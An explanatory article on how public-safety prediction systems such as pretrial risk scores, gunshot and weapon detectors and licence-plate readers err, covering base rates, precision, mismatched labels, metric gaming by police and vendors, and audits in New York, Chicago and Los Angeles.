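# Harms from optimising AI systems for public-safety metrics when predictions are unreliable

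## What public-safety prediction systems do and how they can cause harm

Public-safety prediction systems are computer programs that estimate where danger is likely to arise, or signal that it is already present, so that somebody can respond. Police forces, schools, courts, ambulance services and disaster agencies use them. Some use large machine-learning models, while others add up points on a form. The organisations that build and buy them judge them by public-safety measures, which are numbers that people take to represent how safe a population is, such as recorded crimes, weapons detected or minutes until an ambulance arrives. Each measure is a proxy, a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of what matters, because nobody can count safety directly.

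The outputs of these systems are often wrong. A false alarm can send armed officers into a school or lead to a wrongful detention, and a missed emergency can leave a dying caller without help. Correct outputs can also lead to harm if the response is ineffective or is itself harmful.

### Forecasting, detecting and ranking

Some systems forecast where harm will occur or who will be involved in it. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), a workshop summary, describes an early American tool that borrowed from seismology. Certain property crimes are often followed by similar offences, as earthquakes are by aftershocks, so the tool used the type, time and place of recent incidents to map areas at raised risk. The Chicago police's Strategic Subject List instead used social ties, criminal records and police contacts to try to identify residents at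 high risk of committing gun violence or becoming victims of it.

Other systems detect current dangers. Cameras read number plates and match them against a list of wanted cars, ceiling sensors pick up the sound and flash of gunfire, and software scans live video for a drawn gun. Four of Maryland's 24 school districts had such video software by October 2025, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). None of the systems in that study identifies weapons with complete accuracy, so a person has to check every alert.

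Earthquake warning leaves almost no time for such a check. On 4 December 2025, mobile phones received an alert from the American ShakeAlert network for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. In *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the US Geological Survey (USGS) preliminarily attributed the alert to misleading data from five seismometers. Communication faults had produced false readings from three of them, a fourth had malfunctioned, and a fifth had picked up local noise in a built-up area. The software's safeguards against such signals did not prevent the alert.

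Courts and emergency services also use systems that rank people or calls, so that they can give their limited attention to the highest-scoring cases first. A pretrial risk assessment, for example, gives a judge a score for how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. The judge then chooses among release, release with conditions, bail and jail. According to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), over 60% of the US population lived in places that used such tools.

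### From measure to outcome

Whatever the family, the same chain of steps links the number on a manager's desk to what happens to a person.

1. An organisation chooses a measure, such as weapons detected or recorded burglaries.
2. Developers fit a model. They adjust it on past cases until its scores match the recorded outcomes as closely as they can manage.
3. Someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm or a person acts.
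4. Someone responds: a reviewer, a dispatcher, a police officer, a judge.
5. The organisation records what followed. The record counts towards the measure, and it often becomes data for the next version of the model.

Several people can be involved between a system's prediction and the response to it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) describes the procedure for a weapon-detection system that runs on more than 7,000 cameras. When the software finds an object that resembles a firearm, it alerts trained school safety staff, who validate or cancel the alert. Only validated alerts are supposed to reach the police, but in October 2025 officers went to Kenwood High School over an alert that reviewers had already cancelled. The software's error rate alone would not have predicted that outcome, because the failure was in how people passed on the information.

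Acting on a system's predictions can create a feedback loop, in which its outputs shape the data it later learns from. Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme, used a points system to score people as "chronic offenders". Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told the National Academies workshop that the programme gave five points for certain offences or affiliations and one point for each police contact. Officers sought out people with high scores, and each contact added a point, even if the person had done nothing new. Outcome data are also incomplete because they cover only crimes that the police know about.

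The risk of harm also depends on how hard an organisation tries to improve the measure. Once people make a measure a target, it tends to stop tracking the goal it was meant to represent, which is known as Goodhart's law.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a school district screens 10,000 bags and 50 of them hold a weapon. The counts below are invented.

| | Weapon in bag | No weapon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
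| Alarm | 40 (correct alarms) | 160 (false alarms) | 200 |
| No alarm | 10 (misses) | 9,790 (correct silence) | 9,800 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

A false alarm is an alarm when there is no danger, and a miss is a real danger that the system fails to signal. The base rate is the share of screened cases that are dangerous, here 50 of 10,000 bags, or 0.5%. Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that the system signals, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real dangers, here 40 of 200, or 20%. A vendor could truthfully describe this system as 98.3% accurate because it classified 9,830 bags correctly, but a system that never raised an alarm would be 99.5% accurate.

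Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the district lowered it, the same model scanning the same bags might catch 46 of the 50 weapons but raise 600 alarms in all. Sensitivity would rise to 92% and precision would fall below 8%.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out to be real. A model can rank cases correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every probability is twice what it should be. Poor calibration matters whenever a judge or dispatcher reads the score as a probability.

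Real systems produce numbers much like those in the table. In Copenhagen, software listened to emergency calls and estimated, second by second, the probability that the call concerned a cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) examined 169,049 calls that the software processed, of which 0.7% were confirmed cardiac arrests. The model had a sensitivity of 85.0%, against 77.5% for the human dispatchers, and a precision of 17.8%, against their 55.8%, so it found more of the cardiac arrests but raised far more false alarms. Which is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much a miss does, which neither sensitivity nor precision measures.

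### What "unreliable" can mean

People call a system unreliable for at least three reasons, and they call for different checks.

A prediction system may be wrong on average, meaning that over all the cases it handles, it misses too much, raises too many false alarms, or gives probabilities that are too high or too low. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital alarm for a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm sounded for 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND told the National Academies workshop that only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after the Strategic Subject List began had been on it. The list could therefore have reached only a small part of the city's homicide problem, though this does not prove that the ranking was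 bad, because such a short list could never have covered most victims.

A system may also be unreliable for particular groups or places even when its overall figures are good. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports on the second version of the same hospital alarm, across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, with high variability between institutions, and precision was low. A hospital that knew only the pooled result would not know where in that range it fell. Courts and police forces face the same difficulty when they buy a tool that a vendor developed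 on another population.

Finally, a system that was once accurate may become inaccurate as conditions change. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) showed that the links between risk factors and later arrest change from one birth cohort to the next. They trained models on older cohorts to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to younger people over the period 1995 to 2020. The models systematically overpredicted arrests, whatever the model type or predictors. The error appeared in every racial group, so an audit that only compared groups could have missed it.

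Policy can have a similar effect overnight, for example when a bail reform changes who goes free and with what support. Tools can also go years without an update. Robert Sampson, a co-author of the cohort study, wrote in Vital City, a New York policy journal, that New York City had decided who to release before trial using tools that had not changed in nearly two decades.

### Predicting harm and preventing it

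Even a system that is reliable in all these senses may not help, because predicting an outcome is different from knowing what effect acting on the prediction will have. Liu and colleagues explain the difference with two parables. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know if it will rain, because the umbrella works when it rains and carrying it does not change the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know whether this patient will do better with the drug than without it, which can't be learned from a forecast that the patient will do badly.

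The distinction gives two rules for deciding whom to act on. Y(0) is the harm if nobody acts, Y(1) is the harm if somebody does, X is what is known about the case, t is the threshold, and E is the expected value.

- Acting on risk: act if E[Y(0) | X] > t.
- Acting on effect: act if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t.

In a hypothetical program with one place to give, help would lower one person's risk of harm from 40% to 38% and another's from 20% to 8%. Choosing the person with the higher risk would reduce risk by two percentage points, whereas choosing the person whose risk would fall more would reduce it by twelve.

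Most deployed systems use some version of the risk rule, which works well only if the action most helps the people at highest risk, and it may not. Liu and colleagues describe a programme in one American state that scored unemployed people by how long they were likely to stay on benefits and sent those with high scores to compulsory employment services. Its model predicted better than other states' models, but predicted duration was in general unrelated to how much the services helped. For Cook County, Illinois, they estimated how supervised release affected missed court dates. The benefit was somewhat larger for riskier defendants but differed substantially by race, so a cutoff based on risk alone would not have assigned supervision to the people it helped most. They do not think this analysis is enough to settle policy, and they accept that there can be moral reasons to prioritise the people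 at greatest risk. The effects of an action are also much harder to estimate than risks.

Acting on a forecast can make outcomes worse even when the forecast is accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical case from cancer care. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to cut back, so it keeps the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. To use invented numbers, six-month survival falls from 40% to 20% among these patients and stays at 60% among the others. More patients die under the new policy, but the model now separates the two groups better than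 before, so anyone who monitored only that separation would call the deployment a success.

A more common outcome is that a good prediction changes very little. In the randomised Copenhagen trial, when the software suspected a cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Among the confirmed arrests in the analysis, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a difference of ten percentage points, so a small benefit remains possible. Still, most of the model's advantage over the dispatchers did not carry over into their decisions. If they had heeded every alert, they would have recognised all 22 of the arrests they missed in the alerted group, but they would also have responded to a great many false alerts.

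Police responses to a crime forecast can themselves injure people. Nancy La Vigne, then director of the US National Institute of Justice, told the National Academies workshop that what police do about a predicted hot spot deserves as much attention as the prediction. The same map could lead to better street lighting or to many unlawful searches. Seven Maryland school districts reported that weapon detection systems had made them safer, but the Maryland Center for School Safety found no definitive research showing that such systems reduce incidents.

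A system tuned to raise a safety measure might lower actual safety in several ways. The measure may leave out harm caused by the response, or false alarms may take up officers and ambulances needed for real emergencies. Tuning may favour a model's mistakes over its successes, and the records may then make those mistakes look correct. A developer cannot rule out these problems by testing accuracy on past cases or by watching the measure improve, because the measure itself is in doubt. The evidence has to compare what happened to people after someone acted with what would have happened to them otherwise. For any one person, the records show only one of these outcomes.

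## What a safety measure leaves out and how organisations game it

Police cannot count burglaries directly. They can count only the burglaries that somebody reported and that an officer then wrote down as burglaries, so the official figure is a product of three numbers:

recorded crimes = crimes committed × share that victims report × share of reports that police record correctly

Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year, victims report 60% of them, and police record 90% of those reports correctly. The official count is 540. If residents lose trust in the police and report only 50%, the count falls by 17% to 450, even though the number of burglaries is the same. The count would also fall to 450 if residents still reported 60% but police correctly recorded only 75% of the reports. A police chief judged only on the count would get the same credit for either change as for a real fall in burglaries.

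### When the label is not the danger

A prediction model also has this gap, because developers train it to predict a recorded outcome, called the label. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call the problem "target-construct mismatch", since the label (the target) stands in for what officials want to know (the construct). Three of the systems they examined bear on public safety.

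| System | What officials want to know | What the model predicts | What the score decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, a risk score for courts | How risky it is to release a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release, or the amount of bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a county's child-welfare score | Whether a child is being maltreated | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals | Whether to investigate the family |
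| Facebook's suicide prediction | Whether someone is at risk of suicide | Whether someone was assessed to be at high risk | Whether to refer the person for a welfare check |

Arrests are a poor measure of crime when police patrol some places more heavily than others. Suppose 10% of the young men in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year. Police arrest 40% of the offenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 20% in the other, so the arrest rates are 4% and 2%. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would give the men in the first neighbourhood twice the risk score. Testing it on past cases would not reveal the mistake, because those cases also record arrests rather than offences. Wang and colleagues argue that arrest data in the United States are likely to be biased in this way against Black people, whom the police watch more closely.

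At a bail hearing, the legally relevant risks are that the defendant will flee the jurisdiction or violently harm someone before the trial. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that pretrial tools forecast something much broader, such as the chance of missing any appointment connected with the case. Many people miss a hearing because they have no transport or have confused the time or place. A score that groups them with fugitives exaggerates the danger they pose.

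The size of the exaggeration depends on how many missed hearings are flights. Since anyone who flees also misses the hearing,

P(flight) = P(missed hearing) × P(flight, given a missed hearing).

If 150 of 1,000 released defendants miss a hearing and 10 of those 150 have fled, the average score is 15% while the average risk of flight is 1%. A judge could correct for this by dividing every score by 15 only if the share of missed hearings that are flights were the same for every defendant, which it probably isn't. Suppose a defendant without a car has a 30% chance of missing a hearing, and one in 100 such absences would be a flight. Another defendant, who has savings and relatives abroad, has a 10% chance of missing a hearing, but one in five such absences would be a flight. The score ranks the first defendant as three times as risky, yet the second is almost seven times as likely to flee (2%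 against 0.3%).

The risks a court may consider also vary from place to place. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) notes that New York State law requires judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear, not the risk of re-arrest or violence. A New York judge who used a score that combined missed hearings with re-arrests, as the COMPAS label does, would be weighing a risk that the law excludes and could not separate it out. The broad label also hides a cheaper remedy. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced failures to appear, though a reminder is of little use against someone who intends to flee.

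### Harms that the objective omits

Even a perfect label would cover only the danger that the system is meant to prevent. The police response causes other harms. Officers stop innocent people, frighten bystanders and leave other work, and residents who have been stopped for nothing may be slower to call the police next time. If the objective, the quantity that a developer or manager tries to maximise, leaves out these harms, they have no effect on which setting scores best.

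The school district's bag screening can serve again as an example. Alongside the original threshold and the lower, looser one, add a stricter setting that finds 30 weapons with 40 false alarms. Let D be the number of weapons found and F the number of false alarms, and give each weapon found a value of 100 points. The two objectives are

- narrow objective: 100 × D
- full objective: 100 × D − (s + f + p + t) × F

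where s is the harm of searching an innocent pupil, f the fear among those who see it, p the staff and police time taken from other work, and t the loss of trust. With invented weights of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each false alarm costs 2 points.

| Setting | Weapons found | False alarms | Narrow objective | Full objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 40 | 3,000 | 2,920 |
| Original | 40 | 160 | 4,000 | 3,680 |
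| Loose | 46 | 554 | 4,600 | 3,492 |

With the same model and the same bags, the narrow objective favours the loose setting and the full objective favours the original one. The full objective's result depends on how much harm a false alarm is assumed to do. Below about 1.5 points per false alarm it also favours the loose setting, and above about 8.3 points it favours the strict one. Nobody has measured these harms well, and a district could reasonably put them higher or lower than 2 points. Leaving them out is still a judgement about their size, because it sets each of them to zero.

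*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) distinguishes careless omissions from deliberate ones and observes that nobody can tell them apart by reading the formula. Some of the people harmed may have had no part in the decision and may not know about it, such as a pupil whose bag is searched or a person across town who waits longer for a patrol car.

One common remedy is to add a limit, such as a maximum of 500 false alarms. Laufer and colleagues explain that this is weaker than including the harm in the objective, because a limit rules out some settings but gives no reason to prefer one permitted setting over another. The best-scoring setting therefore tends to be right at the limit. If the district could adjust the threshold freely, it would end up with close to 500 false alarms, even if reducing them to 200 would mean missing only one or two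 more weapons. They also warn against making safety the sole objective. A car is safest when it stays parked, so carmakers who say that safety comes first are in practice trading it against other things.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues think problems of this kind are common enough to justify a presumption against predictive optimisation, their term for machine learning that forecasts an individual's future outcome when that forecast determines a decision about the individual. The term covers pretrial risk scores, but not maps of likely crime locations, which concern places, or weapon detectors, which concern the present.

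One paper opens with a fictional state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. The state expects to cut teenage drivers' accidents by 15% while licensing 10% more teenagers. Because accidents are rare, the developers train the model on speeding violations instead. Families then move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who pass conclude that they are safe drivers and take more risks, so the safety gain disappears.

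To see whether real systems share such flaws, the researchers searched 387 news reports, academic papers, web pages and other sources. They found 47 possible examples, studied eight consequential ones closely, and checked those eight against seven objections. Two of the objections have already come up: a good forecast of harm does not show which action would reduce it, and the label may not match the goal. The other five are as follows.

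- Conditions where a tool is used differ from those where developers built it. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its risk thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. COMPAS had access to 137 features of each defendant, yet a simple linear model with two features was nearly as accurate, and so were people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.
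- Error rates differ between groups in a way that no technical repair can remove.
- People cannot effectively contest a decision when they can neither see nor correct the data behind it. Offering a proper appeal would use up much of the time that the system was supposed to save.
- People adapt to the score. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal, and it is easy to guess which answer is safer.

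The point about groups is a mathematical result, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a tool flags people as high-risk, and in each of two groups it catches 60% of future reoffenders and is right about 60% of the people it flags. In the first group, 50 of 100 people will reoffend. The tool flags 50 people, 30 correctly and 20 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who would not have reoffended (40%). In the second group, 20 of 100 will reoffend. The tool flags 20 people, 12 correctly and 8 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 8 of the 80 who would not have reoffended (10%). Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. Developers could equalise these false-alarm rates only if the tool were right about a different share of the people it flags in each group, or caught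 a different share of reoffenders. Abebe and colleagues add that the constraint applies to any process that assigns risk estimates, including human judgement.

Wang and colleagues report concrete or partial evidence for every objection in all eight systems. They conclude that the burden of proof should move from civil society to developers and the agencies using these tools, who should have to show that the tools are not harmful. But for the life-insurance score, all seven findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which they attribute largely to companies' secrecy and a lack of published research. Their table records whether a flaw is present but not how much harm it does, so it cannot show that a court would do better without the tool. Some of the alternatives they suggest, such as simple public categories or partial lotteries, would suit allocating vaccines or college places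 better than setting bail, and they acknowledge that a lottery may be wrong for bail.

### The reply: some decisions turn on prediction

The best-known defence of such systems appeared eight years before the critique. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, introduced the umbrella example and gave it a mathematical form. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome that somebody would like to forecast, and π the payoff. The effect of changing the decision is

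dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on Y, so estimating it requires a forecast of Y. The second is the value of any change the action makes to Y, so estimating it requires knowing how the action affects Y. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so the second term is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance is worth nothing unless it brings rain, so only the second term matters. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy decisions are closer to the umbrella than economists had recognised.

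Their example is hip and knee replacement for older patients. The operation hurts for months before it helps, so it is futile for someone who will die within the year. Using records of 98,090 American patients, they predicted who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They estimated that reallocating operations from the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The reallocation would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

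Wang and colleagues focus on that last figure. Nearly four of every five patients who lost their place would lose it because of a wrong forecast, and the calculation assumes that all patients with the same level of risk would benefit equally from surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues had already checked whether the riskiest patients showed signs of needing the operation more, such as extra physiotherapy or joint injections, and found no significant difference. That makes the assumption more plausible, but such records cannot show how much a particular patient would value a year of walking without pain.

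The defence is strongest on human error. A judge who decides without a score still makes a forecast, and often a bad one. Ludwig and colleagues report that judges in New York City jailed about 10% of the defendants who presented almost no risk. The judges also released nearly half of a group of defendants whose predicted chance of missing court or being re-arrested was as high as four in five. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were information. In a simulation with the New York data, letting the algorithm decide cut detentions by up to 40% with no rise in missed hearings or crime.

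New York later adopted a tool of this kind. On recent data, the city's previous tool, in use since 2003, would have recommended release for 31.7% of Black defendants and 41.1% of white defendants. The new tool recommended release for 83.9% of Black defendants and 83.5% of white defendants. These figures are for recommendations, not outcomes, and the formal evaluation was still in progress when Ludwig and colleagues wrote. Ludwig's research centre had helped build the new tool. Ludwig and colleagues ask for more research and careful testing, and do not claim that governments should already adopt such systems widely.

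Whether the reply succeeds depends on the decision. Jail prevents a defendant from skipping court, so a judge choosing between jail and release mostly needs to know what the defendant would do if free. That choice is fairly close to the umbrella example. Setting a bail amount is further from it, since Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can itself increase reoffending. The 40% figure also has the problem of labels, because it counts a missed hearing as a failure whether the defendant fled or caught the wrong bus. The records behind it are incomplete too, since nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. The reply does show that an imperfect score may still be better than an unaided judge, but not that the score measures the right thing. Kleinberg and colleagues say that realising the value of machine learning requires specifying which payoffs count.

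### When the measure becomes a target

Even if the people choosing a measure might all have acted in good faith, once budgets, promotions or contracts depend on it, those who produce the figures have a reason to improve them without making the public safer. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more an organisation relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. Abebe and colleagues treat it as another name for Goodhart's law, though Campbell's wording puts more weight on the damage to the work. A traffic unit judged on speeding tickets may write more of them on an easy stretch of road and leave dangerous junctions unwatched.

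CompStat, the New York police department's management system, is the standard example in policing. Police forces around the world have used it or something like it since the 1990s. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes it as combining data-driven decisions with performance management borrowed from private business. Commanders had to account for their precincts' crime figures, which came from reports written by their own officers.

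An officer can lower recorded serious crime by reclassifying an offence. In New York, theft of property worth more than $1,000 is a felony and counts towards the headline figures, but theft of cheaper property does not, so a lower estimate of a stolen bicycle's value can remove a serious crime from the statistics. In 2008, the criminologists John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and Eli Silverman surveyed retired senior officers of the department. More than a hundred said that pressure to show falling crime had led some supervisors and commanders to manipulate the statistics. Former officers who choose to answer a survey may not be typical, and we cannot tell from their recollections how many crimes were reclassified. Stronger evidence comes from the department's own review, in which a committee of former federal prosecutors appointed by the police commissioner reported in 2013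 that misclassified reports might have an appreciable effect on certain recorded crime rates. This evidence does not show that New York's long fall in crime was an illusion, but a model trained on those reports would learn patterns created by commanders' incentives as well as patterns in crime.

### Accuracy that depends on who counts the errors

A vendor can benefit from a favourable definition without altering any records. ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that SoundThinking runs for police departments to detect gunfire. Software filters out other bangs, and staff check the remaining sounds before an alert goes to the police. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a company spokesperson who claimed 97% accuracy across all its police customers over four years and said the firm Edgeworth Analytics had independently verified the figure.

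The accuracy figure for the gunshot detection system depends on the errors that police report to the company that sells it. An alert that nobody disputes counts as correct. Suppose officers answer 1,000 alerts, find evidence of a shooting at 130 and nothing at the other 870, and complain to the company about 30. The system would be rated 97% accurate. Officers who arrive at an empty street usually can't tell whether anyone fired a gun there, and they have little reason to file a complaint, so most possible false alarms are never counted as errors.

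Public auditors have instead counted what officers found when they responded to alerts. Chicago's Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and reported in 2021 that police had recorded evidence of a gun-related crime in about 9% of them. The office also found that some officers had come to view people differently in areas with frequent alerts, an effect that accuracy figures don't measure. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that between 8% and 20% of alerts in the sampled months of 2022 and 2023 were confirmed as shootings.

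These low percentages do not prove that the other alerts were false, because someone can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, with no victim, witness or cartridge case left behind. In June 2023, New York officers answered 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. The system's precision was therefore between 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts was gunfire, and 95%, if all of them were. The higher figure is close to the company's own claim, but the records do not show where in that range the true figure lies. Neither a customer complaint rate nor a confirmation rate measures precision.

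SoundThinking has objected that the audit used the wrong metrics, as Smart Cities Dive reported, and the police department told amNewYork that the system had helped to save lives and catch shooters. The company also published a response by the former police commissioner William Bratton, the civic leader Marc Morial and its chief executive, Ralph Clark. *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024) begins with a recent rise in shootings, citing 30 victims in one week of June, when shootings were 50% higher than a year before. Such a rise is a reason to want gunfire detected, but it has no bearing on how many alerts are real. The claim about saving lives matters more, because a city might accept many fruitless trips to reach a few wounded people sooner. To judge whether that is worthwhile, it would need to know how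 much time and money the trips took and whether anyone survived because of them.

New York City's ShotSpotter contract had a performance standard that counted missed incidents but did not measure whether alerts led to confirmed shootings. The company met its 90% target for avoiding missed incidents in almost every borough. Under this standard, the company does better to send an alert when in doubt. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* describes this as a significant incentive to over-report, with no penalty for false positives.

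Over the eight months that the auditors reviewed, police officers spent time responding to 7,262 incidents that they did not confirm as shootings, about 900 a month. Some of these visits took more than half an hour. The New York City Comptroller (2024) recommended a performance standard that took unconfirmed alerts into account, and a thorough evaluation before any renewal, but the police department agreed to neither. The Comptroller's office later sent back a renewal submitted for registration. It did so on procedural grounds, the only grounds within its authority, and said that the audit had played no part in the decision.

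Evolv Technologies sells walk-through weapon scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals, and advertised that they used artificial intelligence to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, accused the company of making false claims about how well the scanners did this. Its complaint cited a 2022 stabbing in which a pupil brought a seven-inch knife past a school's scanner and used it on another pupil. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims about detection and let certain school customers cancel their contracts. The company said the case was about past marketing language, not the system's value to security. The Commission did not set a minimum detection rate, so schools that kept their scanners still had to find out for themselves how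 many weapons the scanners missed and how many pupils they stopped over harmless items such as laptops.

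## Why rare dangers produce many false alarms and where to set the threshold

When a danger is rare, almost everything a system checks is harmless, so even a low error rate on harmless cases can produce far more false alarms than true ones. The number of pupils a weapon scanner stops for each weapon it finds therefore depends on how many pupils carry weapons as well as on the scanner itself.

### From base rate to precision

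Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. Among N cases, bN are dangerous and the system signals s × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and f × (1 − b)N of those set off an alarm anyway. Precision is the first number of alarms divided by the total:

precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. In the bag-screening example, the false-alarm rate was only 1.6%, yet 80% of the alarms were false.

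The same formula is easier to use as odds:

odds that an alarm is real = b / (1 − b) × s / f

The first factor is the odds of danger before any alarm, and the second is how much an alarm raises them. In the bag example, an alarm multiplies the odds by about 50, from 1:199 to 1:4. The alarm is strong evidence, but the starting odds were so low that the bag is still probably harmless.

The table shows how one detector, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, performs as the danger becomes rarer.

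| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 48% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 111 |

At least half the alarms will be real only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than about s × b. In the last row, the maximum is one false alarm per 11,000 harmless cases, which is hard to achieve and to demonstrate. If a vendor ran 1,000 harmless cases without a false alarm, this would show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which is more than 30 times the maximum allowed.

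In real data from the Copenhagen emergency-call software, most alarms were wrong, even though the false-alarm rate works out at under 3%.

### Seven thousand cameras and two guns

In an invented case, a school district runs weapon-detection software on 7,000 cameras, a scale similar to Baltimore County's camera network. Each camera raises one false alert a year, perhaps over an umbrella or a bag of crisps. Two people a year bring a real gun into view, and the software detects 90% of such guns. Reviewers check every alert, stop 99% of the false ones and pass on all the real ones.

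- False alerts reaching the police: 7,000 × 1% = 70 a year.
- Real alerts reaching the police: 2 × 90% = 1.8 a year.

About 39 of every 40 alerts that police respond to are therefore false, even though each camera errs only once a year and the reviewers are nearly perfect. A more sensitive detector would hardly change this, because even if it caught every gun, the police would receive two real alerts and 70 false ones.

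Better review would help more. Reviewers who stopped 99.9% of the false alerts would leave seven, and they would have to stop 99.97% for half of the responses to involve a real gun. But they see almost 3,900 false alerts for each real one, and a real gun appears on their screens only about once every seven months, so it is optimistic to assume that they would never cancel a real alert. A cancellation also has to reach everyone who might act on the alert, which did not happen at Kenwood High School.

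### Plate readers in Los Angeles

False alarms can also come from the list that a system checks against. Licence plate readers check passing cars against "hot lists" of vehicles that are stolen or linked to a crime or a missing person. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined what Los Angeles police did with these alerts in August and September 2025. The department's cameras read plates 210,568,103 times in those two months, and alerts inside patrol cars flagged 5,911 different plates. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles. In another 161 cases, they confirmed that the plate matched the list, but further investigation showed that the car was not stolen.

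Several news outlets turned these numbers into an error rate of 32.3%, calculated as 161 / (161 + 337). Futurism, quoted in Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*, took it to mean that officers had a one-in-three chance of pulling over an innocent person. The calculation covers only two outcomes and leaves out most of the flagged plates, including 4,575 for which the records show no action. It also leaves out 24 stolen plates found on cars that nobody had reported stolen, and 68 stops that ended in arrests. If none of those overlapped with the 337 recoveries, adding them would lower the rate to 27%.

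Officers had confirmed the plate in all 161 cases, so neither percentage measures how often the cameras misread a plate. The inspector general pointed to outdated records, such as a plate that stays on a hot list after the owner has the car back. An entry stays in the state database until the agency that made it removes it. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* quotes a similar explanation from the police department, which blamed delays by other jurisdictions and by vehicle owners. Faster removal of old entries might have prevented these errors, but a sharper camera or a stricter matching threshold would not have.

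Much of the coverage also blamed the wrong company. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributed the 32.3% to Flock Safety's cameras, and The Record's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety* reported that Flock had wrongly identified the 161 vehicles. The alert data came from Axon cameras inside patrol cars, whereas Flock's cameras in Los Angeles are mounted on poles. Biometric Update's *LAPD’s withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* cautioned against attributing the finding to Flock alone. The department let its Flock agreement expire in July 2026 over who owns and can see the data. According to Fortune (2026), the city also had agreements with Axon and Motorola.

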